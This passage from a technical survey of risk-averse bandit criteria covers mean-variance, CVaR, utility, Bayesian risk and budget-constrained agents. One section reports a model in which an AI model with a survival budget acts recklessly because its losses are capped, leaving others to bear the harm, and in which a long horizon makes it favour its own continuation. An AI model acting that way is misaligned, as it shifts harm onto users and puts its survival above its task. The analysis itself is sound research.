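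The transformation changes where ties occur but doesn't eliminate them. If B's payoffs rise by 0.43, its mean utility equals A's, and utility regret no longer distinguishes the two levers. ε-Greedy run on utilities would then drift towards A for its usual reason, and would behave more cautiously than its utility function implies.

CVaR is harder to reduce to an ordinary bandit. An arm's CVaR is the maximum, over thresholds $x$, of the mean of the transformed reward $x - (x-r)^+/\alpha$. If the threshold were fixed, this would be an ordinary bandit with transformed rewards, but the best threshold differs from arm to arm and depends on distributions the learner does not know.

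### Any function of mean and variance

Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, let the user score an arm by any function $f(\mu, \sigma^2)$ of its mean and variance. They work with losses, so lower scores are better. For every continuous $f$, they construct an algorithm, φ-LCB, whose regret grows like $\ln T$. It estimates each arm's mean and variance, bounds how much the error in those estimates could change $f$, and pulls the arm with the lowest possible score.

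The regret bound depends on how steep $f$ is. For a mean plus a multiple of the variance, the bound grows like $1/\Delta$ as the gap $\Delta$ between two scores shrinks, as it does in the ordinary problem. For a mean plus a multiple of the *standard deviation*, it grows like $1/\Delta^3$, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by eight. This is because when the variance is near zero, a small error in estimating it causes a much larger error in the standard deviation. If the variance is 0 and the estimate is 0.01, the estimated standard deviation is wrong by 0.1.

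A jump in $f$ can make learning fail. In the counterexample of Zimin and colleagues, one arm has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, and $f$ gives that exact pair a bad score and all nearby pairs a good one. Estimates almost never hit the pair exactly, so an optimistic algorithm keeps rating the arm as good. (The other arm in the printed example has a variance of 0.75, which is impossible for losses between 0 and 1, but a fair coin can replace it if the scores are adjusted.) A more natural case is a rule that excludes any arm whose variance reaches a limit, which makes an arm exactly at the limit impossible to classify. If no arm sits on a jump, a modified algorithm recovers logarithmic regret by first pulling each arm until its estimates are clearly on one side of the jump.

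### Scoring the whole sequence of rewards

Cassel and colleagues apply a risk measure to all the rewards the learner collects, whichever arms they came from. As with mean-variance, the best policy may switch arms even when the learner knows the distributions. Suppose there are two rounds and $\alpha$ is below ½, so the score is the smaller of the two rewards. One arm always pays ½. The other pays 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

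- Always pulling the constant arm gives an expected score of 0.5.
- Always pulling the other arm gives 0.585.
- Pulling the other arm first, then switching to the constant arm if it paid ½, gives 0.6.

After a reward of ½, a higher second reward cannot improve the score, so there is no longer any reason to gamble.

For most criteria, the advantage of switching between arms fades over many rounds. A learner who pulls the arms in fixed proportions draws rewards from a mixture of the arms' distributions. Cassel and colleagues prove that some fixed set of proportions is optimal in the limit if the criterion is continuous on such mixtures and each arm's observed rewards converge to its true distribution in a suitable sense. If the criterion is also quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture never scores higher than the best of the arms in it, pulling a single arm is enough.

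CVaR has this property because it is the highest of many scores, one for each threshold, and each score is linear in the distribution. A mixture of arms has to use the same threshold for all of them, whereas each arm on its own can use its best one. Mean-variance also has the property, because mixing arms with different means only adds variance.

A mixture of arms beats any single arm when the score rewards a balance between them. If one arm always gives 0, the other always gives 1, and the aim is an average reward as close as possible to ½, an even split hits the target. Either arm alone misses it by ½. Cassel and colleagues found no established risk criterion that rewards a balance in this way. In a later version of their work, *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, they note that some distortion risk measures and cumulative prospect theory do not meet their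 conditions. Maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a previous peak, lies outside the framework because it depends on the order of the rewards.

Scoring the whole sequence of rewards can penalize exploration much more than scoring each arm separately. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of ½, the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha = 0.25$. A learner who divides the pulls evenly gets a reward of 0 in about a quarter of all rounds. These rounds make up the worst quarter, so the sequence scores 0, the same as if the learner had always pulled the second arm. When each arm is scored separately, the same learner loses only half as much as one who always pulls the second arm.

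The sequence score also differs from the arm's own score by chance. Over 10,000 tosses of the fair coin with $\alpha = 0.5$, the sequence has an expected CVaR of about 0.004, although the coin's CVaR is 0, because some ones enter the worst half in runs with more ones than zeros, and the score is never below 0. The difference multiplied by the number of rounds is about 40, and this product grows like $\sqrt T$. For this reason Cassel and colleagues guarantee only about $\sqrt T$ total regret for U-UCB on CVaR in general. They obtain $\ln T$ if the reward distributions have positive density around the percentile $\alpha$, a condition that coins do not meet.

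Baudry and colleagues prefer the arm-by-arm definition because it is easier to interpret. Zimin and colleagues prefer it because it does not penalise switching between equally good arms.

A learner's own random choices are another source of risk. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies CVaR to these alone in problems such as ski rental, where someone must decide each day whether to keep renting skis or buy them without knowing how long the season will last. The best fixed rule costs at most about twice as much as the best choice made knowing the season's length. Choosing the purchase day at random lowers this worst-case ratio to about 1.58 in expectation, but some runs do worse than that. When time is measured in whole days and the skier puts enough weight on the worst runs, the fixed rule becomes optimal again.

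### Caution about unknown means

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the learner's uncertainty about an arm's mean instead of to its payoffs. (Their $\alpha$ runs the other way, with values near 1 meaning more caution.) In the simplest case, an arm with noise level $\sigma$ has a posterior for its mean that is centred near the average reward and has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N_a}$. The average over the worst 10% of this posterior is

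$$\hat\mu_a - 1.75\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N_a}} .$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is about 0.18 after 100 pulls and 0.018 after 10,000. The score is UCB with the sign of the bonus reversed, so a learner who always pulled the highest-scoring arm would stick with familiar arms.

Wang and Zhou's algorithm explores by drawing several values from each arm's posterior and choosing the arm whose lowest draw is highest. When the objective is the worst 10% of outcomes, it makes ten draws per arm. With a single draw, it is ordinary Thompson sampling. If two arms have both averaged 0.5, one over 1,000 pulls and the other over 10, Thompson sampling chooses the less familiar arm half of the time, while the ten-draw version chooses it only about once in 300 rounds.

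Wang and Zhou bound two kinds of regret. "Bayesian risk regret" compares the chosen arm with the one that looks best to a cautious observer who has the same data, and it grows like $\sqrt T \ln T$. This guarantee is weak on its own, because a learner who always picks the arm with the best cautious score has zero Bayesian risk regret by definition, even if early bad luck has left that learner on the wrong arm permanently. Their bound on conventional regret, which is also sublinear, is therefore more informative.

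This kind of caution is closer to what ε-Greedy does than CVaR on payoffs is, since it concerns arms the learner knows little about. Their model gives every arm the same noise level, so it has no safe or risky arms in the usual sense. If the noise levels differed, the noisier of two tied arms would have the larger penalty at equal pull counts, but the penalty would vanish as pulls accumulated.

### A budget that can run out

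Caution can also come from the rules of the problem. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an AI agent that maximises its total reward but has a budget, which rises and falls with the rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the process stops. The value of having budget $b$ in round $t$ under a given policy is

$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b, R)\big] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b') .$$

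The first term understates large losses because the agent can lose no more than its budget (limited liability). The sum covers only futures in which the agent survives, which makes safety valuable. Neither term contains a utility function or a penalty for variance.

In their example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a user who leaves if the user's accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

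| Answer | Rewards | Mean | Mean with losses limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | +10 with probability 0.95, −100 with probability 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one has the highest mean. With one round left, it would give the same answer at any budget below 50.

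More remaining rounds have the opposite effect, because a 5% chance of ending the conversation is also a 5% chance of losing all later rewards. In the computed policies, the agent stops taking the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough budget makes the agent risk-neutral, a small budget with a long horizon can make it choose the action most likely to keep it going, and a small budget near the end makes it reckless.

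Recklessness is a problem if somebody else bears the losses that the agent does not. Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user to −1,000 would not help, because the assistant with a budget of 10 would still treat the loss as −10. The designer has to make a safe action more attractive, here by raising the reward for asking from 1 to more than 9. This works only if some action never leads to the bad outcome.

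This agent has no preference between levers A and B, despite the risk of ruin. Both means are zero, so the rounds it would miss after running out have zero expected reward. If both levers paid 0.1 more per pull, the agent would prefer A when its budget was small and the horizon long. If B instead paid ±100 and the budget were 10, one pull of B would be worth +45 to the agent. The model assumes the agent knows all the probabilities, so it leaves open how a learner should explore when exploring can end the process.

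### The criteria compared

The next table includes the criteria from earlier sections. It omits light-tailed regret, which still ranks arms by their means.

| Criterion | What it ranks | Separates tied arms? | Can justify giving up mean reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | Arms, by mean | No | No |
| Risk neutrality | Algorithms, by how often they choose each tied arm in the limit | No, it requires equal treatment | No |
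| Mean-variance | Arms or reward sequences | Yes, if their variances differ | Yes, up to the extra variance divided by $\rho$ |
| CVaR | Arms or reward sequences, by the average of the worst outcomes | Yes, if their worst outcomes differ | Yes, by an amount that depends on $\alpha$ |
| Expected utility | Arms, by mean utility | Yes, if $u$ is curved and their mean utilities differ | Yes, up to the certainty equivalent |
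| Function of mean and variance | Arms | Only if the function depends on variance | Depends on the function |
| Bayesian risk | Arms, by a cautious estimate of the mean | Only while the learner is less sure about one of them | Only by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Reward with a survival budget | Actions, given the budget and the rounds left | Sometimes, in favour of either arm | Yes, for safety or for a gamble |
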